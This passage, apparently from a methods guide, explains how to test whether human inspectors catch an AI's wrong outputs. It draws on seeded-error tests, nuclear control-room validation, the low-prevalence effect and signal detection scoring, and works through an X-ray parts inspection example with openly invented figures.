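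Testers should report the results separately for correct and wrong AI outputs, because the AI can improve the total while making users worse at catching its errors. Here is an invented result for 1,000 damaged parts:

| Damaged parts | Released without the AI | Released with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 980 that the AI flags | 44 | 10 |
| 20 that the AI clears | 6 | 8 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 18 |

The AI cuts the number of damaged parts released by almost two thirds. But among the 20 damaged parts it wrongly clears, inspectors miss more than they would alone. Wrong clearances make up a much larger share of a test than of daily work, so the testers have to weight the two rows by their frequencies in daily work before adding them up.

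A comparison roughly doubles the number of readings. An improvement also doesn't show that inspectors meet an absolute minimum, because they can do much better with the AI and still catch only 75% of its errors. But if the sessions with the AI contain enough seeded errors, they can also serve as a seeded-error test. Where nobody could do the job without the AI, testers can still compare two interfaces.

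### Full-task simulation with whole crews

Full-task simulation reproduces the whole job, with a complete crew, the complete interface, and the usual procedures and interruptions. It tests whether the crew can keep operations safe under all these conditions at once. In a seeded-error test, an inspector may instead sit at a quiet desk, with no phone calls, no colleagues asking for a second opinion, and no shift ending with an image half read.

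The nuclear industry has a well-developed version of this design, called integrated system validation. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), known in the industry as NUREG-0711, sets out how NRC staff review the human factors work behind a plant. It defines integrated system validation as an evaluation that uses performance-based tests to determine whether hardware, software and personnel together meet performance requirements and support safe operation.

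In their 1997 report, which explains the method in detail, O'Hara and colleagues argue that a complex plant's performance depends on how its parts interact, so testing components separately is not enough. For the same reason, they reject simulators that include only the screens a scenario needs. Operators might lose time searching the other screens or misuse one of them, and these problems would not appear in a partial simulator.

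The team running a validation should have some independence from the designers. The participants should be actual operators, excluding anyone who works for the design organisation, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked for being especially good. The tests should cover normal staffing, minimum staffing and the handover between shifts.

The team then samples scenarios along three dimensions. Plant conditions range from routine start-up to instrument failures, the loss of displays and serious accidents. Personnel tasks include every human action identified as important in the risk analysis, and the team should consider situations where it is critical that a person monitors an automatic system. Situational factors are conditions known to worsen performance, such as fatigue, noise, or a sudden burst of signals after a long quiet spell. The sample must not lean towards scenarios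 that are familiar, easy to run or certain to end well. For each scenario, the team writes down the starting conditions, the events and their timing, and when to stop. It also scripts the answers of staff who play people outside the control room.

Performance measures cover the state of the plant, the operators' tasks, their awareness of the situation and their mental workload. The team lists in advance what operators should do in each scenario, so it can detect omissions as well as wrong actions. Measuring only the final state of the plant would miss a crew that misunderstood the situation when the plant still ended up in an acceptable state. O'Hara and colleagues point to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which operators misjudged the plant's condition and the plant later lost critical safety functions.

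Each measure needs an acceptance criterion, which can come from four sources:

| Source of the criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Engineering requirement | The crew completes a critical action within the time that the safety analysis allows |
| Benchmark system | Workload is no higher than at an existing plant with a good record |
| Norm | Workload stays within a range established by many earlier evaluations |
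| Expert judgement | Experienced operators define acceptable communication within the crew |

O'Hara and colleagues insist that the team presume the design unacceptable until the data show otherwise. If the team presumed it acceptable, a small or sloppy test would help the developer, because noisy data would rarely be clear enough to overturn that presumption. The same applies to AI oversight, where a team that tests only six inspectors could easily find no evidence that they miss errors, even if they do.

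An integrated system validation can take months. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, completed one in 2018. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), three crews of six operators first had nine weeks of lectures and ten weeks of simulator training. The 12 evaluated scenarios took another 11 weeks. NuScale had run a smaller test in 2016 to justify its plan for six operators to run 12 reactors from one control room. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, two crews in that test each completed three scenarios chosen for high workload, safety impact and risk.

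The regulator checked the method as well as the result. NRC staff reviewed NuScale's scenarios and test plan before the validation, so that NuScale could address any problems first. In a later audit, NRC staff checked whether NuScale had documented and ranked the design problems it found, and whether the resulting design changes undermined the validation. A developer of an AI system would benefit from the same early review, because without it the developer might run 11 weeks of scenarios before learning that the assessor rejects them.

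Even this large effort produces few trials. If each of the three crews had run all 12 scenarios, with one wrong AI output per run, there would have been 36 trials, or three per scenario. That is far too few for a reliable catch rate in any one scenario. O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that validations often lack enough data under constant conditions for the usual statistics, and recommend combining quantitative and qualitative analysis. Full-task simulation can test a limit that every run must meet, such as a deadline for a critical action, and it is good at finding faults in teamwork, staffing and procedures. It can verify a catch rate only if the testers add many more trials.

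Simulation also can't fully reproduce the stakes. Operators in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong, so they watch more closely than on an ordinary night. They also lose nothing by taking the safe action. O'Hara and colleagues describe an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in which an operator did not start an emergency cooling method that the procedures called for. The method would have released radioactive water into the containment building and shut the plant for a long clean-up. An inspector may readily hold a doubtful part in a test, but hesitate when an airline is waiting for the aircraft.

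Parts of the method remain unsettled. John O'Hara's paper in the proceedings of a 2015 OECD Nuclear Energy Agency workshop, *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (NEA, 2017), lists problems that practitioners repeatedly faced. They were unsure how many scenarios were enough, how to set criteria for measures such as situation awareness, and how large a difference from a benchmark should worry them. For choosing scenarios, O'Hara suggests edge-centred testing, which concentrates on demanding decisions where the combination of people and machine may be weak. The engineering association IEEE (2022) has since published a guide to validation at nuclear facilities.

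Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that operators may have to diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. A simulation for these operators should include faults that develop gradually as well as single wrong outputs.

### Logged overrides from trial operation

In trial operation, users do their real work with the AI while the organisation keeps its existing safeguards in place. The software logs every AI output, what the user did with it and how long that took. Experts later review the overrides, decide which were right, and look for patterns. If inspectors keep overriding flags on one type of bracket, the AI probably misclassifies that type. If one inspector approves most images within five seconds, she is probably not examining them.

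A log shows what users change in real work, under real deadlines and without the artificial alertness of a test. It also takes little effort to collect once the system is running. But it omits errors that nobody noticed. Suppose a log contains 18 correct overrides of wrong clearances. The log would be the same whether the AI made 20 wrong clearances, for a catch rate of 90%, or 60, for a catch rate of 30%.

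Checking a sample of the outputs that users accepted can fill this gap when errors are common. It doesn't work well when they are rare. In the X-ray example, inspectors release about 93,000 parts after a clearance, and two of these are damaged. The shop would have to re-examine roughly 47,000 parts to expect to find even one. (Hidden test items in daily work avoid this problem, because the testers know where those errors are.)

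The wrong override rate is much easier to get from a log. Every part an inspector holds gets another inspection, which establishes whether the part was sound. Almost all of the AI's clearances are correct, so their total number is close enough to the number of correct clearances, even if a few wrong ones went unnoticed. If the shop finds 1,900 needless holds among about 95,000 clearances, the rate is 2%.

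### Comparing the designs

| Design | Question it answers | Cost | Can it verify a minimum catch rate? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability validation | Where does the design lead users into error? | Days of sessions with a small group | No | Faults that affect few users |
| Seeded-error test | What share of wrong outputs do users catch? | Weeks of user time, plus cases with known answers | Yes | Whether the AI made users worse |
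| Controlled comparison | Does the AI or a new interface change how well users perform? | About twice a seeded-error test | Yes, with enough seeded errors | Teamwork and competing tasks |
| Full-task simulation | Can the whole crew cope in realistic operation? | Months, plus a simulator | Rarely, because it yields few trials | Behaviour when mistakes have real costs |
| Override logs | What do users change in real work? | Low once the system is running | No, but they can verify a maximum wrong override rate | Errors nobody noticed |

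### A rule for choosing

Every system should go through usability validation first. It is cheap, and it can catch problems that would ruin any later test, such as a banner that hides part of the image. Some nuclear developers also validate in phases during design. According to NEA, designers like this because it lowers the risk of finding a serious problem when the design is nearly finished.

The severity of a missed error determines whether the developer needs to measure a catch rate. If a missed error only means redoing some work, usability validation followed by a review of the logs is usually enough. If the safety assessment relies on users to prevent serious harm, the developer needs a seeded-error test or a comparison that contains one.

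Testers can use the AI's own errors if the trial will contain enough of them and someone can check every output to establish the correct answers. Otherwise, the testers should seed errors. To estimate how many errors the trial will contain, they can multiply the number of outputs they can afford to test by the AI's error rate. For example, if an AI tool makes a mistake in 3% of the letters it transcribes, about 60 of 2,000 letters will contain mistakes, and a second typist can check all 2,000 to find them.

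Time pressure determines how much of the job the test must reproduce. If the output is held until the user decides, a test at a realistic workstation is enough. If users have to intervene within seconds, do other work at the same time or depend on colleagues, the developer also needs full-task simulation. Langer and colleagues note that overseeing a system such as an autonomous vehicle may require vigilance over long periods, so the sessions should be long too. If errors have severe consequences and users have little time to act, the best plan is to measure the catch rate in many short trials on a simpler set-up, then use the simulation to check whether users still catch errors while doing the rest of their job.

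A controlled comparison is necessary whenever the claim is about the AI's effect, for example that it doesn't make users perform worse or that a new interface is at least as good as the old one.

In the X-ray shop, a missed AI error can put a cracked part back on an aircraft. The AI makes such errors once in 5,000 images, and the part stays on the bench until the inspector signs. The shop should therefore start with a usability validation, fix what it finds, and then run a seeded-error test on both day and night shifts to verify the 90% minimum. If the shop also adopts the three-percentage-point limit on the AI's influence, it needs a second set of readings without the AI, which would add about 34 shifts to a test with 200 wrong clearances. A trial operation can then confirm the 2% limit in real work.

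Each inspector reads alone, so the shop doesn't need a simulation on the scale of a nuclear control room. Observing a few complete shifts would still be sensible, because problems such as an image left half-read at handover won't show up at a test desk. If the shop let the AI release parts unless an inspector objected within 30 seconds, inspectors would be supervising under time pressure, perhaps with several parts moving at once. The shop would then have to simulate the whole job before relying on them to catch errors.

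## Preparing the errors, the users and the working conditions

The catch rate from a seeded-error test applies to daily work only if the errors, users and working conditions in the test resemble the real ones. Many mistakes in preparing a test leave signs in the data, which testers will find more easily if they decide beforehand what to look for.

### Collecting and sampling real errors

The best errors to seed are ones the AI has made. To collect them, the shop takes archived images of parts it has already confirmed to be damaged and runs the AI on them. It should use the version of the AI it plans to put into service, and images the developer did not use for training, because an AI usually makes fewer errors on images it learned from. If the AI wrongly clears 2% of damaged parts, the shop needs about 5,000 images of damaged parts to find 100 wrong clearances.

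Testers then sort the errors by type, severity and visibility (how easily a competent person could see that the output is wrong). *AI Mismatches* (2025), which presents a method for identifying potential harms before development, plots how easily people can detect an error against the effort needed to mitigate it. Errors that are hard to detect and hard to correct deserve the most test cases.

Testers should measure how visible the damage is rather than guess. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) used the share of each threat's appearances that screeners missed over a year to calculate how hard it was to recognise. The shop has no such record, but it can ask five inspectors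 who won't take part in the test to read the images without the AI, and count how many find the damage.

The testers then draw cases from every group, with extra cases from rare but severe groups. Here is an invented result:

| Wrong clearances | Share of the AI's real errors | Share of the test | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion, easy to see | 50% | 25% | 98% |
| Corrosion, hard to see | 40% | 25% | 80% |
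| Cracks | 10% | 50% | 70% |

The plain average over all test cases is 79.5%, which is too low because half the cases are cracks. Weighting each group by its share of the real errors gives 0.5 × 98% + 0.4 × 80% + 0.1 × 70%, or 88%. Riz à Porta and colleagues made a similar correction because they had deliberately included more missed images than a random sample would contain.

If inspectors catch every error in the test, the errors were probably too easy to spot. If almost all of them miss the same error, the testers should check whether the damage is visible on the screen.

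The test also needs some false alarms. In the first experiment of *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), the AI raised none, and participants praised it for highlighting people they could not possibly see themselves. Users who never meet a false alarm have little reason to doubt a flag. In the shop's data, this lack of doubt would show up as inspectors confirming flags within seconds.

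### Constructed errors and their telltale signs

When the AI has made too few real errors for a test, testers have to construct some. The simplest way is to take an image that the AI flagged correctly and change the output to "cleared". The damage is real but probably easier to see than the damage the AI misses, which would make the catch rate too high. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing images in which the damage has the same measured visibility as in the real errors.

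Adding artificial damage to an image of a sound part can leave visible traces. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected threat images from their airport. The screeners saw artefacts in 24% of the images, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged 26% to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, and 34% had at least one of the two problems. The problems affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag. A screener who spots an artefact can score a hit without searching for weapons in the normal way.

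Testers can check their own images by mixing real and constructed errors and asking inspectors outside the test to tell them apart. If the inspectors do clearly better than guessing, the constructed errors need more work. The testers should also ask about cues outside the image, such as a short delay before a seeded image loads. If inspectors in the test catch constructed errors more often, or faster, than equally visible real errors, that is also a warning sign.

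### Omissions and plausible text

An omission is an error in which the AI reports nothing when it should have reported something. Testers need to count omissions separately, because an overall reliability figure can hide how few there are. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave participants an automated aid that was right 85% of the time. In each block of 60 images, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon. Each participant completed two blocks, and so encountered only two omissions. The experiment was mainly about time pressure and similar influences. A test of whether users catch omissions would need many more omissions per participant.

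The answer key for an omission must list everything the AI should have reported. Otherwise, a user who adds one of two missing findings may get credit for correcting the whole omission.

Language models also produce errors in fluent, plausible text. For example, a model that summarises inspection reports might write that a crack is within limits when the report gives the crack's length but no limit. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, so the user can catch the error only by opening the report. In one of their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people checking an AI agent's long record of its steps missed small errors that had a large impact. A test should therefore include small errors deep inside long outputs as well as obvious ones. Testers should keep the model's own wording wherever possible, because users may notice a change of style in a rewritten sentence.

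The seeded errors should also include ones that get past the shortcuts users take. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who work with software agents, which are AI systems that plan and write code largely by themselves. One shortcut it describes is treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. A trial of code review should therefore include code that passes its tests but does the wrong thing. If users catch nearly all errors except these, they are probably relying on the test results. The developers also configured agents beforehand, planned with them and watched them work, so a trial in which users see only finished code covers only part of their oversight.

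### Who decides the correct answers

Physical evidence is the most reliable way to establish the correct answers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, hid 100 test mammograms (breast X-rays) in the daily work of a hospital's radiologists. Biopsies had confirmed the 50 cancers, and the 50 normal cases had shown no evidence of cancer for at least two years afterwards.

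But some of the cancer images were taken one or two years before the diagnosis, and a radiologist had read them as normal at the time. The study radiologist decided that these cancers were visible in hindsight. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many cancers radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%, and depend on whether the reviewer knows about the later diagnosis. Whoever decides whether damage is visible should therefore read the image without knowing what was found later.

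Where no physical check is possible, two experts can judge each case independently, without seeing the AI's output. They should not work for the developer or take part in the test. If they disagree, a third expert decides. If the third expert is unsure, the testers leave the case out of the score and report how many they left out.

More experts won't help if they all tend to make the same mistake. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability:

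P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When each person has less than a 50% chance of spotting a problem, a majority of three is less likely to spot it than one person alone. For example, if each person independently finds 40% of the cancerous cells, a majority of three finds about 35%. One precaution is to have the experts work through a set in which damaged and sound parts are about equally common.

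If several skilled inspectors all give the same "wrong" answer, that is a sign that the answer key is wrong. The testers should recheck such cases under a rule they wrote beforehand, and apply that rule to catches as well as misses. If they recheck only the misses, their corrections can only raise the catch rate.

### Why users miss more errors when errors are rare

The X-ray shop needs seeded errors because its AI wrongly clears only one part in 5,000. Even if 5% of parts were damaged instead of 1%, the AI would wrongly clear one in 1,000, and a natural sample of 1,000 images would have a 37% chance of containing no wrong clearances. But a seeding rate of 5% makes errors 250 times as common as in the shop's daily work.

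Including errors more often than they occur in normal use can inflate the catch rate, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. This is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that first examined it in visual search. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%.

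Evans and colleagues tested the effect in a real clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms into the work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the hidden cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session where half the cases were cancers, and they missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic, so those seven were detectable. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, but they argue that the other differences are unlikely to explain the result. If anything, they would expect radiologists to be more motivated when the patients seem real.

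People can become much worse at detecting things that appear very rarely. Mitroff and Biggs analysed about 200 million trials from a smartphone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage. According to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Game players have less at stake than inspectors, and the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. But the shop's wrong clearances are even rarer, at 0.02%.

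Experience does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how strongly prevalence affected them. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also fail to detect fake IDs when these are rare.

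Caruso and colleagues also found that when targets were rare, people on average required much more evidence before reporting one (a standardised difference of 1.80). Psychologists call this required amount of evidence the criterion. Rarity did not reliably change average sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from everything else. The 1.80 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

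Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they could change their last answer. Later work suggests that allowing corrections helps less when the search is difficult. A test should therefore give users the same chance to revise an answer as they would have at work.

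In most of these experiments, people searched for targets without an AI. But to catch a wrong clearance, an inspector has to find rare damage that the AI has not marked, so the prevalence effect probably applies to her too. The testers should treat a catch rate measured with frequent errors as optimistic.

### Allowing for rarity in the test

The most direct remedy is a long test in which errors are rare. In a special session, this quickly takes too long to be practical. At a seeding rate of 0.5%, 200 errors would require 40,000 images, or 333 shifts. Hiding the errors in daily work takes much less extra time, because the inspectors are doing their normal job. If ten inspectors each handle 600 images a week, including one seeded error, the shop collects 200 trials in 20 weeks, at a rate of about 0.17%. That is still eight times the natural rate, but 30 times lower than 5%.

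Seeding errors also changes how well people catch them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 images. They found more of these targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra images with known targets and revealed the answer after each extra image. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was larger for the kind that appeared more often among the extra images. If half the seeded errors in the X-ray test are cracks, inspectors may become unusually good at finding cracks. Testers can check for this by giving another group of inspectors the natural mix of errors and comparing the two groups' catch rates for cracks.

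A second remedy is to use several seeding rates and see how the catch rate changes. Suppose inspectors catch 94% of errors at a rate of 10%, 91% at 5% and 88% at 2.5%. The estimated catch rate at 0.02% depends on the curve used. A straight line through the two lowest rates gives 85%. If the catch rate instead falls three percentage points each time the seeding rate halves, the estimate is about 67%. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between prevalence and the criterion, while *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports a logarithmic relation for the game data. Few laboratory studies go below 1%, so nobody can choose between such curves with confidence. The shop doesn't need to choose in this example because both estimates are below 90%.

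Inspectors should work at each error rate in separate sessions, because habits from one rate carry over to the next. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites evidence that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off over a few dozen trials. Testers can therefore leave seeded errors out of the first few dozen images in each session. If the catch rate still changes over the session, the inspectors may have been adjusting.

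The third remedy corrects the estimate with a figure from daily work. If rarity changes only the criterion, sensitivity should be the same in the test and at work. Sensitivity is:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(wrong override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose inspectors catch 92% of errors in the test and wrongly hold 2% of correctly cleared parts. Their sensitivity is 1.41 − (−2.05), or 3.46. Suppose also that, according to the logs, they wrongly hold only 0.5% of such parts in daily work, where z is −2.58. If their sensitivity is the same, z for the catch rate must be 3.46 − 2.58, or 0.88, which corresponds to a catch rate of about 81%.

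The mammogram study suggests caution with this method. In the laboratory, the radiologists found 88% of cancers and wrongly reported 27% of normal cases. In the clinic, they wrongly reported 20%. From that rate, the formula predicts that they would find 83% of cancers, but they found 70%. Because the correction explains only part of the drop, it can show that a result may be too optimistic, but it cannot prove that users meet a minimum.

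Feedback during the test should also match feedback on the job. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect of prevalence in experiments where participants saw the right answer after every trial. If inspectors rarely learn on the job whether they were right, they should not be told after every test image.

### Choosing the users

The participants should be people who do the job. Tests with students can show whether the rarity of errors or time pressure has an effect, but not what share of errors a certified inspector catches. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of a system that recognises mines in sonar images, used untrained participants and cautions that trained operators would be quicker to spot the system's errors. The study did not test this expectation, but the possibility is a good reason to test the operators themselves.

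The shop should draw names at random from the roster, within groups for shift and years of experience. If the manager asks for volunteers, the most confident inspectors may come forward. To detect this, testers can compare the participants' experience and usual speed with those of the whole workforce. They should also report a catch rate for each person, because an average of 90% could come from some inspectors who catch 98% and others who catch 70%. (The number of participants depends on the precision needed, and some regulators set a minimum.)

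As in a nuclear validation, participants should be independent of the developer, and they should not have helped to label the images. Recruiting outsiders can be difficult. In the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, 12 of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, partly because confidentiality made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. A company that needs its customers' staff for a test should arrange access early. If it has to include some of its own staff, it should report their results separately. A higher catch rate among them would be a warning that their results may not represent those of outside users.

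Participants should take the shop's standard one-day course from the usual instructor, without a special lesson on the AI's weak spots. If the catch rate climbs during the first hours, the course may have been too short, or participants may still be learning how the test works. Testers can tell which by letting the next group practise with the test set-up first.

### Reproducing the working conditions

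Time pressure can change how much of an image people examine. Rieger and colleagues gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to search each luggage image for weapons. Participants had to uncover parts of the image with a mouse. Those with five seconds detected weapons less well and uncovered less of the image before deciding it contained no weapon. An automated aid did not make up for the lost time, and overall it made performance worse.

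Users may also miss errors during long sessions in which few occur. In a video surveillance simulation described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), participants missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. A 20-minute session would not reveal such lapses.

Users also develop trust in an AI that is nearly always right. An inspector who normally encounters a wrong clearance about once in two months has a 64% chance of encountering one in the first 20 images of a test with a 5% seeding rate. An obvious error may make her more wary than a subtle one. The train study found that participants rated the AI lower when it missed people who were easy to see, and *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that errors on easy tasks reduce use of a tool more than errors on hard ones.

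For the shop, these points lead to the following set-up:

| Condition | In the test | Sign of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Workload and time pressure | The usual queue of 15 images an hour | Inspectors take longer per image than in the daily log |
| Interruptions | Phone calls and questions at the usual rate | Inspectors leave far fewer images half-read than at work |
| Session length | Full day and night shifts, with errors in every hour | Few seeded errors fall late in the shift |
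| Trust | A week of work with the AI before the first seeded error | The catch rate jumps after an inspector notices her first error |

Each inspector meets her first seeded error under the conditions closest to daily work, because nothing in the test has yet made her suspicious. Testers should report the catch rate for these first errors separately, even though a test with ten inspectors includes only ten of them.

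### What to tell participants

A user who expects errors searches longer and needs less evidence to report one. Chen and Howe raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% by adding extra images, and told observers to expect them. The observers took 22.8 seconds on average to answer that no target was present, compared with 13.5 seconds without the extra images. In a second experiment, with imitation tumours, observers found more targets but also raised more false alarms. The observers both knew about the extra targets and saw them often, so the experiments can't separate the two influences.

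The testers should warn participants about AI errors in the same words that users will hear at work. If the introduction says the test measures "how well you catch the AI's errors", participants will probably catch more errors than users would at work. Telling participants that errors are rare won't undo the effect of frequent seeded errors. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, expectations that people form from experience affect their search differently from expectations based on instructions.

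Being watched can also improve performance. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which video recording raised detection overall, although rare targets remained harder to find than common ones. The shop can use the software's normal log instead of a camera or an observer. To check whether inspectors were unusually alert, the testers compare how often they wrongly hold cleared parts in the test and on ordinary shifts. If the rate is 6% in the test and 2% at work, the inspectors were probably looking harder for errors during the test, which would make the catch rate too high as well.

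### Consent, concealment and debriefing

Participants can agree to concealed errors without knowing when the errors will appear. All 14 radiologists in the mammogram study gave written consent, and the hospital's ethics board approved the study. The researchers gave the inserted cases fictitious names and identification numbers, and kept the readings out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to enter a final abnormal report. None reported recognising a case as inserted.

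The shop could follow the same procedure. It would ask the inspectors to agree to a study in which test images may appear over the next six months, and make clear that they can refuse without consequences. A test image must never lead to a decision about a real part, so the software would block its release and remove it from the parts record. The shop would also have to allow for the time inspectors spend on test images while real parts wait.

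Agreeing to be tested makes inspectors somewhat more alert, and so does each message telling them that an error they caught was a test. A long study period with few errors limits both effects. Telling inspectors that the AI makes no mistakes would avoid both effects, but it would be a lie about safety equipment, and inspectors who believed it might release a damaged part during the test. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra targets because they considered it impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic.

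In a study of the AI system, the testers should also keep inspectors' individual scores from the employer and tell the inspectors so in advance, because people whose jobs depend on the result are likely to search harder than usual. Under EU rules, for example, airport screeners who find too few of the fake threats projected into X-ray images must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

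At the end, the testers first ask each inspector whether she suspected that some images were tests and, if so, when and why. Only then do they tell her which images were tests, show her the errors she missed and let her withdraw her data. They can use her answers to compare her catch rate before and after she became suspicious. If inspectors caught 75% of errors before they became suspicious and 93% afterwards, 75% is the better estimate of their catch rate in daily work.

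## Scoring the test and setting the number of trials

A seeded-error test at the X-ray shop produces a log of what every inspector did with every image. To draw a conclusion, the testers need a rule for scoring each response and enough responses that luck can't explain a good result. They have to set the rule and the number of responses before the first session.

### Scoring each trial

In each trial, one user deals with one AI output. Under the shop's requirement, an inspector catches a wrong clearance if she holds the part and marks the damage within four minutes of opening the image. Anything else is a miss, and the testers record the step at which it went wrong:

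| AI output | What the inspector does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clearance | Releases the part without noticing the damage | Miss (not noticed) |
| Wrong clearance | Sees the damage, takes it for a harmless scratch and releases the part | Miss (wrong judgement) |
| Wrong clearance | Holds the part but marks a sound area | Miss (wrong correction) |
| Wrong clearance | Holds the part and marks the damage after five minutes | Miss (too late) |
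| Wrong clearance | Holds the part and marks the damage within four minutes | Catch |
| Correct clearance | Releases the part | Correct acceptance |
| Correct clearance | Holds the part | Wrong override |

Some cases need special scoring rules. If an inspector changes her mind, her last response within the four minutes counts. If she asks a colleague, the trial can still count as a catch, provided the shop allows this in daily work. If the software freezes, the testers discard the trial regardless of what she had done, and report how many trials they discarded for this reason.

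Noticing is the hardest step to score, because an inspector who sees the damage and dismisses it leaves the same log entry as one who never saw it. Testers have to ask people what they noticed, and the answers depend on how the question is phrased. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a study with 48 participants, the AI became less reliable during the experiment. Afterwards, 12.5% of the participants reported noticing a decline, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system. Testers should therefore ask everyone the same question in the same words, and use the answers to work out why people missed errors, never to decide whether the test has passed.

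### Why the catch rate needs a second number

Inspectors could reach a catch rate of 100% by holding every part, which is why the requirement also limits wrong overrides. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), an encyclopedia article, gives a similar example from memory research. A participant studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw this one" each time. The participant could have an excellent memory, or could remember nothing and always say yes. The test needs new faces to distinguish these two cases, and a test of inspectors likewise needs correct AI outputs to show whether they can tell right from wrong.

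A single accuracy figure doesn't measure how well inspectors catch errors. In a session with 10 wrong clearances and 180 correct ones, an inspector who approves everything is right 95% of the time.

A NASA guidebook on testing inspectors of aerospace parts with small numbers of flawed specimens requires 95% confidence that an inspector detects more than 90% of flaws. It also sets a separate limit on false calls, which is 1% in its examples.

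### Separating ability from caution

Using two rates can make groups hard to compare. If one group of inspectors catches more errors but also holds more sound parts, it may be better at finding damage or just more willing to hold a part. Signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues apply to the oversight of AI systems, separates sensitivity from response bias, the tendency to report an error given the evidence a person perceives.

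In the theory's simplest version, each image gives the inspector some impression, weak or strong, that the AI is wrong. Wrong clearances usually give a stronger impression than correct ones, but the two overlap, because a faint crack can look like nothing and a scratch on a sound part can look like a crack. The inspector holds the part if the impression is stronger than some threshold, which is her criterion. The impressions from wrong clearances and those from correct clearances each form a bell curve, and both curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between the peaks:

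d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the catch rate, F is the wrong override rate, and z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of wrong clearances and wrongly hold 5% of correctly cleared parts. Then z(H) is 1.282 and z(F) is −1.645, so d′ is about 2.93 and c is about 0.18. The positive c means the inspectors lean slightly towards leaving the AI's output alone.

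The sign of c depends on what counts as the signal. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c means people tend to accept the AI's advice, whereas in the formulas above it means they tend to reject it. Anyone comparing results from different studies should first check what each study counts as the signal.

Wixted shows how much the percentage of correct answers can mislead. One participant recognises 84% of old faces and wrongly says "old" to 16% of new ones, so 84% of the answers are correct. Another recognises 98% of old faces but also says "old" to half of the new ones, so only 74% of the answers are correct. Both have a d′ of 2, which means they are equally good at telling old faces from new and differ only in how readily they say "old".

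An AI's interface can change the criterion without changing accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. But people given a recommendation needed less evidence before saying that the theme was present, while those given only tools for exploring the evidence did not differ significantly from people working alone. Participants were looking for a theme rather than an AI error, so the experiment doesn't give a catch rate. It does show that comparing two interfaces by accuracy alone can miss a change in the kind of mistake people make.

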